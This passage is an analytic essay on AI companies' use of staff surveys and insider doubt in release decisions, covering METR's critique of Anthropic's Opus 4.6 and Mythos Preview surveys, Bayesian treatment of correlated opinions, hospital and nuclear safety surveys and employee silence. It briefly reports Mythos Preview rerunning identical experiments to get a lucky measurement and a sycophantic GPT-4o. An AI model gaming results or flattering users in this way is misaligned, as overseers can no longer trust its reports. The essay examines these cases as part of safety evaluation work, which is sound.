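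The survey's wording also slightly favoured one answer. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, and its opening sentence told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level out or in. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue and thought it acceptable to tell people what a survey was for, but wanted more neutral wording.

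The lesser of METR's two concerns about the follow-up conversations was that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than on a form, and that Anthropic had contacted only those whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The more serious concern was that one of the five had never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be right, but an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not say. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review but left it out of the updated one because it expected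 Anthropic to correct the report.

METR graded the sample size as only a minor issue, which makes sense because a larger sample would not have made the answers more precise. If a thousand people had ticked "<50% chance", readers would still not know whether they meant 1 per cent or 49. Still, Anthropic can reach more people when it wants to. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers about how they use Claude, and The State of AI, an industry news site, mentions an internal poll of 130 research staff.

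Two further objections would apply even to a perfect survey. First, models could speed up AI research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by doing all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic had treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing for this in any detail. METR thought this assumption was probably correct, but the 16 people surveyed build language models and have no special knowledge of how soon Claude could replace a virologist.

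In the end, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report. Its agreement does little to justify basing release decisions on the survey, because evidence from months of public use isn't available when a company decides whether to release a model.

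### What 0 of 16 can tell us

Even taken at face value, a result of 0 out of 16 leaves a good deal of room for disagreement among the staff who were not asked. Suppose that the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, and that a share *p* of all those staff would have said yes. The chance that 16 people chosen at random would all say no is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This falls to 5 per cent when

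*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

If more than about 17 per cent of the staff would have said yes, the chance that all 16 people in a sample would say no is less than one in twenty. Statisticians call 17 per cent the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. For the four researchers in the Opus 4 survey, the bound is about 53 per cent, so a majority of their colleagues could have disagreed with them. If 132 people had all said no, the bound would have been about 2 per cent.

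The 17 per cent figure is an upper limit on the share of researchers who thought Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, not the probability that it had. If Anthropic had asked every researcher it employs and all of them had said no, there would be no sampling error, but the model could still have crossed the threshold. The researchers had mostly used it with similar tools, so they could all have underrated it for the same reason.

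The staff may also have put the chance that the model had crossed the threshold higher than 17 per cent. If all 16 had thought there was a 40 per cent chance of a drop-in replacement within three months, each would have chosen the lowest answer. The result would still have been 0 of 16, with a bound of 17 per cent.

To turn the answers into a probability, one would need to know how often staff say no about models that can do the job. Anthropic has no record of this because, by its own account, none of the four models in the table could do it.

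The bound also assumes that the sample was random and that the first answers were all no, and neither was true. Originally, 5 of the 16 respondents said that a replacement was likely or already possible, which gives an upper bound of about 55 per cent by the same method. In this case, the choice of whose answers to revisit made more difference than the sample size. The follow-ups lowered the bound from 55 to 17 per cent, while tripling the sample to 48, with everyone saying no, would have lowered it only from 17 to 6 per cent.

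### Mythos Preview

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50 per cent chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. The model's *System Card* (2026) says that Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall "with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but that it did not hold one this time. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections two weeks earlier, though nothing published shows that this was why Anthropic did not hold the dialogue.

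Leaving the answers alone was an improvement, even though Anthropic told readers which way it expected them to move. It also allows a comparison with the first answers for Opus 4.6. The share hardly changed, from 5 of 16 (31 per cent) to 5 of 18 (28 per cent), although the headline result rose from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18. (This assumes that the one person who said "already" is not also among the four.) Anthropic considered Mythos Preview far more capable than any earlier model, so a survey that gives almost the same result for both is not a sensitive measure. With so few respondents, it could also have missed a real shift.

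Mythos Preview would probably have failed the 2025 pass mark on productivity, though not on the question about replacement. Technical staff estimated that they were around four times as productive with the model as they would be with no AI help. That figure was a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of extreme answers, whereas the old limit was a median of three times. Failing would have meant only that the survey could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic had warned in 2025 that the pass mark might change, and by April 2026 it was judging models against the new threshold anyway.

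A model would meet that threshold if it doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic argued that a fourfold gain in personal productivity falls well short of this, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger for progress to double. This is plausible, but it depends on the company's estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which outsiders cannot easily check.

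Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using Mythos Preview every day, rather than on the survey as before. From that experience, its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. This was still staff judgement, but it rested on one person's conversations and observations, without a fixed question or a count of answers. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to show to others, and that it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

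Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to give outsiders some idea of the reasons for the staff's votes. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. In another, it wrote a technical tutorial that still contained errors after the user had twice asked it to check the facts. These examples are more useful than the 18 votes because a reader can see what went wrong. But Anthropic found them by searching staff complaints about Claude, and a search through staff praise would have given a different impression.

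In the first weeks of internal use, employees made several claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed these up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. It acknowledged that checking only the favourable claims introduces some bias. The Opus 4.6 follow-ups had the same bias, since they also checked only claims that the model was powerful.

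### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. According to a news story carried by the investment platform Webull, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The risk rating for automated research rose from "very low" in Anthropic's own February summary to "low" in August, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report on ai.rud.is, describes it as staying at "low" with noticeably less conviction.

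A critic could say that Anthropic has kept finding reasons why each new model falls short. The company has also published most of the material such a critic would need, including the original answers from the Opus 4.6 survey. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August report, credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

Better measurements will not remove the need for judgement. The State of AI cites one of Anthropic's own counts, in which the daily amount of merged code from a typical engineer there grew eightfold between 2024 and the spring quarter of 2026. The company called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Judging whether AI has doubled the pace of research requires an estimate of the pace without AI, and Anthropic's researchers are among the few people with any basis for a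 guess. One reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that outsiders should write the survey they would like AI companies to give their researchers. An outsider would have had no reason to put "we don't expect to see" above the most important question, as Anthropic's survey did.

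## How much should an insider's doubt change the estimate of risk?

A committee deciding on a release already has some estimate of the risk, based on its tests and on how earlier releases turned out. Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence, such as doubt among the staff, should move that estimate. The committee multiplies the odds of failure by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often such doubt appears before failures than before successes.

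Suppose that 5 per cent of releases go badly, and that most of the staff consulted express doubt before 60 per cent of the bad releases and 20 per cent of the good ones. These numbers are purely illustrative, because no AI company is known to have measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 releases, 50 go badly and 950 go well. Staff doubt 30 of the bad ones and 190 of the good ones, so 30 of the 220 doubted releases go badly, or about 14 per cent. In symbols:

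P(bad | doubt) = P(doubt | bad) × P(bad) / [P(doubt | bad) × P(bad) + P(doubt | good) × P(good)]

= (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

Most staff are content with the other 780 releases, of which 20, or about 2.6 per cent, go badly. Calculating with odds gives the same results. Doubt has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3, so it raises the odds of a bad release from 1:19 to 3:19. The absence of doubt has a ratio of 40/80, so it halves the odds.

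Doubted releases therefore go badly about five times as often as undoubted ones, but still only 14 per cent of the time. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad release would do and what would be lost by delaying.

The answer also depends heavily on how often staff doubt releases that turn out fine. Only that figure varies in the table.

| Share of good releases that staff doubt | Risk when staff doubt | Risk when they do not |
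| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 39% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 14% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 6% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 5% | 5.0% |

In the last row, staff doubt good and bad releases equally often, so even sincere doubt is no use as a warning.

A company could fairly quickly estimate how often its staff doubt releases that turn out well, but estimating how often they doubt releases that go badly is harder. Suppose it recorded their opinion before 100 releases, five of which went badly. If they had doubted 19 of the 95 good releases, the true rate of doubt for good releases would probably lie between 13 and 29 per cent. If they had also doubted three of the five bad ones, the true rate for bad releases could be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. Narrowing that range would require many more bad releases, which one hopes no AI company will have, so companies will have to use near misses or borrow figures from other industries.

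### Sixteen colleagues are not sixteen witnesses

Applying Bayes' rule separately to each person's doubts can greatly overstate the risk if those doubts aren't independent. If sixteen people had doubts, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, treating them as independent would multiply the odds of disaster by 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, which could lead the committee to treat disaster as almost certain.

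Colleagues' doubts are not independent, because the people who hold them have mostly seen the same test results and discussed them with each other. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine judgements, notes that even people who decide separately tend to rely on similar information or process it in similar ways. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) points out that when people can see each other's predictions, their answers become more alike and the group can become less accurate.

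Statisticians handle this by calculating how many independent answers a set of related answers is worth. The average of *n* independent answers has a variance of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of a single answer. If every pair of answers has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average rises to (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). A smaller number of independent answers would have the same variance, and that effective number is

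*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 16 people and a correlation *r* of 0.3, the effective number of independent witnesses is 16/5.5, or about 3. A bigger survey barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 3.3. Asking 132 people instead of 16 would raise the effective number by less than 0.5.

Nobody has measured the correlation among an AI company's staff, so 0.3 is another illustrative figure. But even a weak correlation makes a difference. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as the typical correlation among learners at the same site. At 0.05, sixteen people would count as about nine.

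The correlation limits how much one can learn about the model from the staff's opinion, though it has little bearing on how well 16 answers represent that opinion. One can roughly treat 16 doubters as 2.9 independent ones. If each doubt has a likelihood ratio of 3, they raise a 5 per cent risk to about 56 per cent, which is alarming but far from certain. If each confident colleague instead halved the odds of disaster, 16 independent colleagues would cut a 5 per cent risk to less than one in a million, but 2.9 would cut it only to about 0.7 per cent. A unanimous answer such as Anthropic's 0 of 16 is therefore less decisive than it looks.

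Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine AI models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar quality would have been wrong about once in 5,000.

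People did better in Kohli's comparison, where ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But Kohli drew those answers at random from the pool for each question, so the estimate reflects only differences in difficulty between questions. Ten answers from colleagues who share the same training and have read the same reports would probably be worth less.

In each of the three most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the models came from different developers. Similarly, a company might survey people from sixteen different teams and gain little if they all rely on the same test results. It would learn more by adding one person who has tested something the others have not. In Kohli's tests, the best single model matched or beat the whole panel, though nobody could have identified it without knowing the right answers.

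The committee must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it has already raised its risk estimate because a filter failed a test, it should not raise the estimate again because ten people who read about the failure are now worried.

### Staff surveys and later performance

Staff surveys at hospitals and nuclear plants offer better evidence than accident reports, because researchers can survey nearly every site, good and bad, and compare the answers with how each site performs.

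The annual staff survey of England's National Health Service asks employees whether they would be happy with the standard of care if a friend or relative needed treatment at their hospital. Researchers at Imperial College London compared the 2009 answers of more than 60,000 staff at 147 hospital trusts with each trust's death rate, adjusted for the kinds of patient it treated. Trusts whose staff were happier with the care had somewhat lower mortality. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was −0.30, so in a random pair of trusts, the one whose staff were happier with the care would have the lower mortality about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

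Staff also reported how satisfied they were with the care they personally gave, and those answers did not correlate with mortality. An engineer may know her own component better than anyone, but her satisfaction with it is unlikely to distinguish a good product from a bad one. Asking whether she would trust the whole product with someone she cares about may work better.

The usual example is Mid Staffordshire, a hospital where Sir Robert Francis led inquiries into serious failures of care. *The friends and family test*, a study of what makes NHS staff willing to recommend their employer, notes that the inquiries found that staff concerns about the emergency department were a warning that went unheeded. The public inquiry called for staff feedback to be "not only encouraged but insisted upon". Imperial College London's *Staff satisfaction at hospitals may affect the quality of patient care*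 suggests that regular surveys might have prevented the decline.

That is possible, but with a correlation of −0.30, many hospitals have unhappy staff and ordinary death rates. Inspecting the lowest-scoring fifth of trusts would have meant about 29 visits. A poor score would have been a good reason to inspect Mid Staffordshire, but not enough to close its emergency department.

*How does staff and patient feedback on hospital quality relate to mortality* (Borrelli, Birch and Spencer, 2023) made a similar comparison for 128 English hospital providers between 2016 and 2019. Staff recommendations were again associated with lower mortality, while patients' recommendations were not. But the relationship was weak, since staff recommendations, the response rate and the date together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in mortality.

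Borrelli and colleagues also noticed that the result depended on who replied. In the annual survey, which 44 per cent of staff answered, 70 per cent of respondents said they would recommend their hospital. In the short poll each spring, which far fewer people answered, 80 per cent said they would. Dissatisfied staff seem to have ignored the short polls, so a company should be suspicious of a favourable result from a small share of its employees.

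Staff shortages could make hospital employees unhappy and also make patients less safe. In that case, unhappy staff would still be a warning sign, so the shared cause would hardly matter for a forecast. But raising morale alone would not save patients.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, could test whether opinions about safety predicted later performance, because they had data for both the year of their survey and the year after. In the summer of 2010, the nuclear industry's own institute asked about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 US nuclear sites to rate statements about safety at their plant. The sites made up 97 per cent of those operating. About 48 per cent of the people invited replied, giving 2,876 usable responses. The table shows how sites' average scores correlated with some measures of their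 performance. A negative number means that sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems.

| Measure | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Inspection findings with a wider underlying cause | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
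| Rate of injuries at work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

With only 63 sites, correlations between about −0.25 and 0.25 could easily be due to chance. Morrow and colleagues found no reliable link between the overall score and injuries in either year, although the 2011 figure narrowly missed statistical significance.

With a correlation of −0.27, a low survey score is a modest warning of shutdowns. If scores and shutdowns both followed a bell curve, a site in the lowest-scoring fifth would have about a 10 per cent chance of being among the worst 5 per cent for shutdowns the following year. A low score would double the estimated risk, whereas doubt nearly tripled it in the invented example. Shutdowns are too rare to follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the example somewhat overstated how much staff doubt should raise the estimate.

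The survey also included statements about the respondent's own conduct, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Respondents rated these 6.5 out of 7 on average, and the ratings had little connection with most measures of performance. As with the hospital staff, respondents' answers about their workplace were more informative than their answers about themselves.

No US plant had a serious nuclear accident in those two years, so Morrow and colleagues could compare the scores only with lesser problems. Similarly, a survey at a frontier AI company might predict bugs and embarrassing answers but fail to predict a catastrophe.

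### When more complaints are a good sign

Nuclear sites with low scores received more safety allegations the next year, and the link was strongest where staff thought colleagues were slow to identify and report problems. Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees go to the regulator when they are less confident that their own plant will deal with a concern. A company with many complaints might therefore be in trouble.

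Companies that used their internal reporting channels more actively tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports by employees at more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to their summary, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), an increase of one standard deviation in use of these channels was associated with 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9 per cent less paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent.

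Stubben and Welch conclude that all companies have problems and that internal reports mostly measure how well managers hear about them. In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), which supplies reporting systems and provided the data, they contrast this with earlier research that linked complaints to outsiders to more lawsuits later.

The differences are small, and better management could explain them. Companies that used their internal reporting systems heavily were also more profitable, and large companies with weak governance used them less than other large companies did. The reports also covered matters such as harassment and theft, so they are only indirect evidence about doubts over a product's design. Still, a company would probably be making a mistake if it treated a rise in internal reports as bad news and rewarded managers for reducing the number.

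Bayes' rule helps explain why a raw count is so ambiguous. In another invented example, 5 per cent of releases go badly at each of two companies, but staff voice doubts readily at one and rarely at the other.

| | Staff speak readily | Staff rarely speak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad releases about which someone voices doubt | 90% | 10% |
| Good releases about which someone voices doubt | 50% | 2% |
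| Risk after someone voices doubt | 9% | 21% |
| Risk after nobody does | 1% | 4.6% |

A voiced doubt is more alarming at the quiet company, where people speak only when they are very worried. But silence there lowers the risk only from 5 to 4.6 per cent, while at the open company it lowers the risk to about 1 per cent. A committee needs to know how freely people normally speak before it can interpret a complaint or the lack of one.

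The employees who told Mills that their companies could not safely release their strongest models resemble the nuclear workers who went to the regulator. The employees' decision to talk to a reporter suggests that some of them had lost faith in internal channels.

### Developers who misjudged their own tools

People can work with a system every day and still be wrong about what it does for them. METR was sceptical of Anthropic's staff survey partly because of a randomised trial of AI coding tools it had run in 2025.

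For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI.

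The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the programmers thought it had taken 80.

They had recorded the time for each task themselves, and these records contradicted their general impression. A company that wants to know whether a tool helps, or whether a safeguard slows attackers down, should therefore prefer its employees' records to their general impressions.

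Outsiders did even worse. Economists predicted a 39 per cent time saving and machine learning experts 38 per cent, both missing the true figure by nearly 60 percentage points, compared with 43 for the programmers' own forecast. Although the trial is a reason to distrust everyone's intuition about productivity, it doesn't justify preferring an outsider's.

Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the slowdown would hold in other settings. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and the tools dated from early 2025. The estimate was also imprecise because the study had only 16 participants, and its confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent.

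Later evidence suggests that the slowdown has gone. METR (2026) reported on a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The true gain is therefore probably larger. These results do not show that people have become better at estimating the gain.

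METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the results give further reason for caution. The typical respondent said that AI made work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

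If Anthropic's researchers make the same mistake, Claude is further from replacing a colleague than they think, and relying on their answers was safer than it looked. But an employee can overestimate how much a model helps today and still underestimate what it could do with better tools in three months. METR's trials did not test such forecasts.

The best person to ask is whoever has seen the relevant evidence, and who that is depends on the question. METR advises AI companies to ask managers or productivity researchers how much value AI adds, rather than asking employees about their own work. This is sensible for productivity, which a manager can compare across a team. It would have been poor advice for the space shuttle, where managers estimated the danger far less accurately than engineers did.

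### What to ask insiders

The programmers in METR's trial had to compare what happened with how the same task would have gone without AI, which they never saw. They could have said much more reliably whether the AI's code contained a bug they had to fix. Employees of an AI company are similarly good witnesses to known defects, skipped or shortened tests, and unreported bad results.

One witness is enough when the committee can check the claim. If an engineer reports that nobody tested a filter in other languages, the committee can look for the test results. If there are none, the missing test is the evidence, and it doesn't matter how many people complained or how correlated their opinions were. The committee can then have the test run and, if the filter passes, set that doubt aside.

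Insiders are much less reliable on the probability of a rare disaster, because their experience gives them little chance to learn it. An engineer who has worked on twenty releases would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no disasters if the risk were 5 per cent per release, and an 82 per cent chance if it were 1 per cent. A clean record hardly helps her distinguish between those two risks, and it doesn't help her judge a risk of one in 10,000. It is better to start from a base rate, where one exists, and ask her what makes this release more or less dangerous than the previous ones.

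A new kind of failure has no base rate, and the builders may not have imagined it. Testers may still notice something odd, as OpenAI's did when they found the flattering version of GPT-4o slightly off. A tester in that position cannot give a meaningful probability, but she can describe what the model did and say which part she cannot explain. The committee can then ask for further tests of that behaviour before it decides.

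## Why do people with doubts stay silent?

A tester who sees a model do something odd can help a release committee only if she reports it, and most employees have at some time kept a worry to themselves. In interviews for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), 34 of 40 employees recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss.

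Movchan Agency, a communications agency, surveyed AI workers in October 2026. Mousicos reports that 82 per cent of respondents had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent had done so more than once. The number of respondents and how the agency found them are unknown, so the result may not hold for the staff of frontier companies. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so someone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count among the 82 per cent. Since Milliken and colleagues found much the same share two decades earlier, the figure is poor evidence that AI companies are worse than other employers.

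The figure is lower when people are asked about present fear. HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* describes a survey by Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour to their employer, but the survey covered people who use AI at work rather than those who build it.

### Fear for a job or a reputation

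An employee who raises a doubt suffers the consequences herself, often immediately, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. She may never be able to prove that speaking up helped, because if no accident happens, nobody can show that she prevented one.

For *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007), Detert and Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 employees of a large technology company. About half felt that speaking up was unsafe, partly because of rumours about colleagues who had made a bold remark in public and soon no longer worked there. Staff can therefore stay afraid for years after a single dismissal, or even without one. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may discourage their former colleagues from speaking up, whatever the real reason for it, because people act on what they believe happened.

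In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson described unwritten rules that employees follow without testing them, such as not criticising something the boss helped create, not embarrassing the boss in front of others, and not reporting a problem without solid data or a solution. The rule about data is especially bad for early warnings. Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern about the O-rings, and OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off. They spoke up anyway, but a more cautious person with the same evidence would have waited for numbers.

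Reputation matters even to people who are in no danger of losing their jobs. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview about the beliefs of AI researchers, reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. A former OpenAI employee, commenting on the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, wrote that a company might also penalise a critic in subtler ways, such as being less willing to collaborate with him on research, enforcing its confidentiality rules more strictly against him, or making life harder for his friends who still work there. These penalties are hard to prove, so a policy against retaliation will probably not prevent them.

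### Shares and exit agreements

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest (become the employee's property) over several years. According to Sohail, in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, a typical OpenAI package in 2023 included about $2 million of equity over four years, on top of a salary of at least $300,000. If the shares vested evenly, someone who lost her job after a year would forfeit $1.5 million of equity. In the Movchan survey, 40 per cent named fear of losing equity as a reason for their silence, and 42 per cent feared that the industry would blacklist them.

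OpenAI went further and threatened to take away equity that had already vested. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed in May 2024 that its exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Gizmodo reports that some departing employees had only a week to decide whether to sign.

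*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. They could not mention the agreement, so outsiders could easily take their silence to mean that they had no serious criticisms. Some had gone on to jobs in AI policy or safety testing, where people would expect them to speak up if they knew of a problem.

Within a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release people who had already signed, unless the clause also bound the company (CNBC). Because of this exception, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

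In a reply quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman wrote that he had not known about the threat to equity but should have. According to Gizmodo, however, his signature reportedly appears on some of the documents that contained the threat. A year later, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and was supporting one side of a lawsuit. Even so, employees who believe him have less reason to trust OpenAI's later promises about speaking freely.

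The release also left some people unsure what they could say. One former employee wrote under the forum post that his email from OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement. He asked the company for permission before telling anyone. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly said they were released, and that count did not show how many were still bound.

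The effect of the exit agreement itself is easy to overrate. The commenter who described the subtler penalties had signed it, and said that fear of losing money had never affected any decision they made. The commenter thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to prevent criticism, because they cover anything an employee has seen inside the company. OpenAI's changes left those agreements in place and did not protect unvested shares.

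Confidentiality may explain why the former employees who organised the open letter of June 2024 offered so little detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the press coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Alternatively, he may have known of no worse incident and worried mainly about where the company was heading.

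### Loyalty and the wish to keep influence

Some people stay silent because they care about the outcome and want to keep their influence over it. Gladstone AI, which wrote the US government-commissioned report of March 2024, heard privately from employees of leading AI companies who were afraid of catastrophe. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told TIME that many of them expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they went public.

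Staying silent can be a sensible choice. An engineer who keeps her place in the review meeting may prevent more harm than one who resigns and gives an interview. But the same reasoning applies to the next release and the one after that, so she may keep her influence for years without using it. An employee who thinks her company is more careful than its competitors has another reason to stay silent, since public criticism might help them.

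Loyalty to colleagues also keeps people silent. The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed often kept quiet to avoid damaging a relationship or getting someone else into trouble. On a small team, doubting a safeguard usually means doubting a teammate's work.

### Believing that everyone else is confident

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed how hard people find it to contradict a unanimous group. He seated a student among several others who were secretly working for him, and asked each person to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the helpers all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. In those rounds, the 123 students he tested went along with the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

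When one helper gave the right answer, students made about a quarter as many errors. In one version, the dissenter chose a line even further off than the majority's, and the students' error rate still fell to 9 per cent. An engineer who raises a mistaken objection may therefore make it easier for a colleague to raise a good one. When students could write their answers privately, errors fell by about two-thirds, so many of those who conformed aloud had known the right answer.

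Later researchers have mostly found the same effect, but its size varies. Perrin and Spencer (1980) repeated the experiment with British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry, and saw only one conforming answer in 396 trials. When they tested young men on probation, with probation officers as the majority, conformity was about as common as in Asch's work. Bond and Smith (1996) analysed 133 such experiments from 17 countries and concluded that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. But Franzen and Mader (2023) tested 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33 per cent, close to the original. Paying participants for correct answers reduced it to 25 per cent.

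Engineers in a release meeting probably conform at least as much as Asch's subjects did, even though the British results might suggest that technical staff are fairly resistant to group pressure. The engineers face people with power over them, as the men on probation did, and the evidence they have to judge is far less clear than the length of a line.

Each person who stays silent also misleads the others, who take the silence for confidence and keep quiet themselves. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Westphal and Bednar (2005) found it among outside directors of American companies, who tended to underestimate how many fellow directors shared their concerns about strategy. Those who did were less likely to speak up, and their companies were more likely to persist with a failing strategy. These directors were senior and their job was to challenge management, so there is little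 reason to expect junior engineers to do better.

### Leaving it to someone else

When many people know about a problem, each can assume that another will report it. Darley and Latané (1968) had students talk over an intercom with someone who then appeared to have a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were.

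The other listeners were recordings, but if five real people had each acted independently with a probability of 31 per cent, the chance that at least one would go for help would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent. For two people at 62 per cent each, it would have been 86 per cent. On this calculation, a problem that five people know about is no more likely to reach a manager than one that only one person knows about, even though a manager might feel safer with five people watching.

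The seizure was sudden and the students barely knew each other, so the figures will not apply to a software team. But anyone at an AI company who has seen a bad test result, and knows the safety team has seen it too, could also reason that someone else will act. Everyone copied in on Boeing's 2016 emails about a faulty sensor could have checked the answer, which was wrong, but it seems nobody did.

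### Expecting nothing to change

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Morrison and Milliken argued that managers cause much of their employees' silence. Managers who dislike criticism, or who believe that employees are selfish and that management knows best, tend to centralise decisions and provide few ways to object. Employees talk to each other and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The paper is theoretical and contains no measurements, but interviews that Milliken and colleagues published three years later are consistent with it. A quarter of the people they interviewed said they had kept quiet because speaking up would achieve nothing, slightly more than the share who mentioned punishment.

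A survey of the crew of Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, found both fear and a sense of futility. The rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Lloyd's Register, an inspection company, carried out the survey for Transocean, the rig's owner, and told Energy Voice that the purpose was to understand the company's safety culture. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2010), relaying a New York Times report, the survey took place on 12–16 March, before the explosion, so nobody chose the questions with the explosion in mind.

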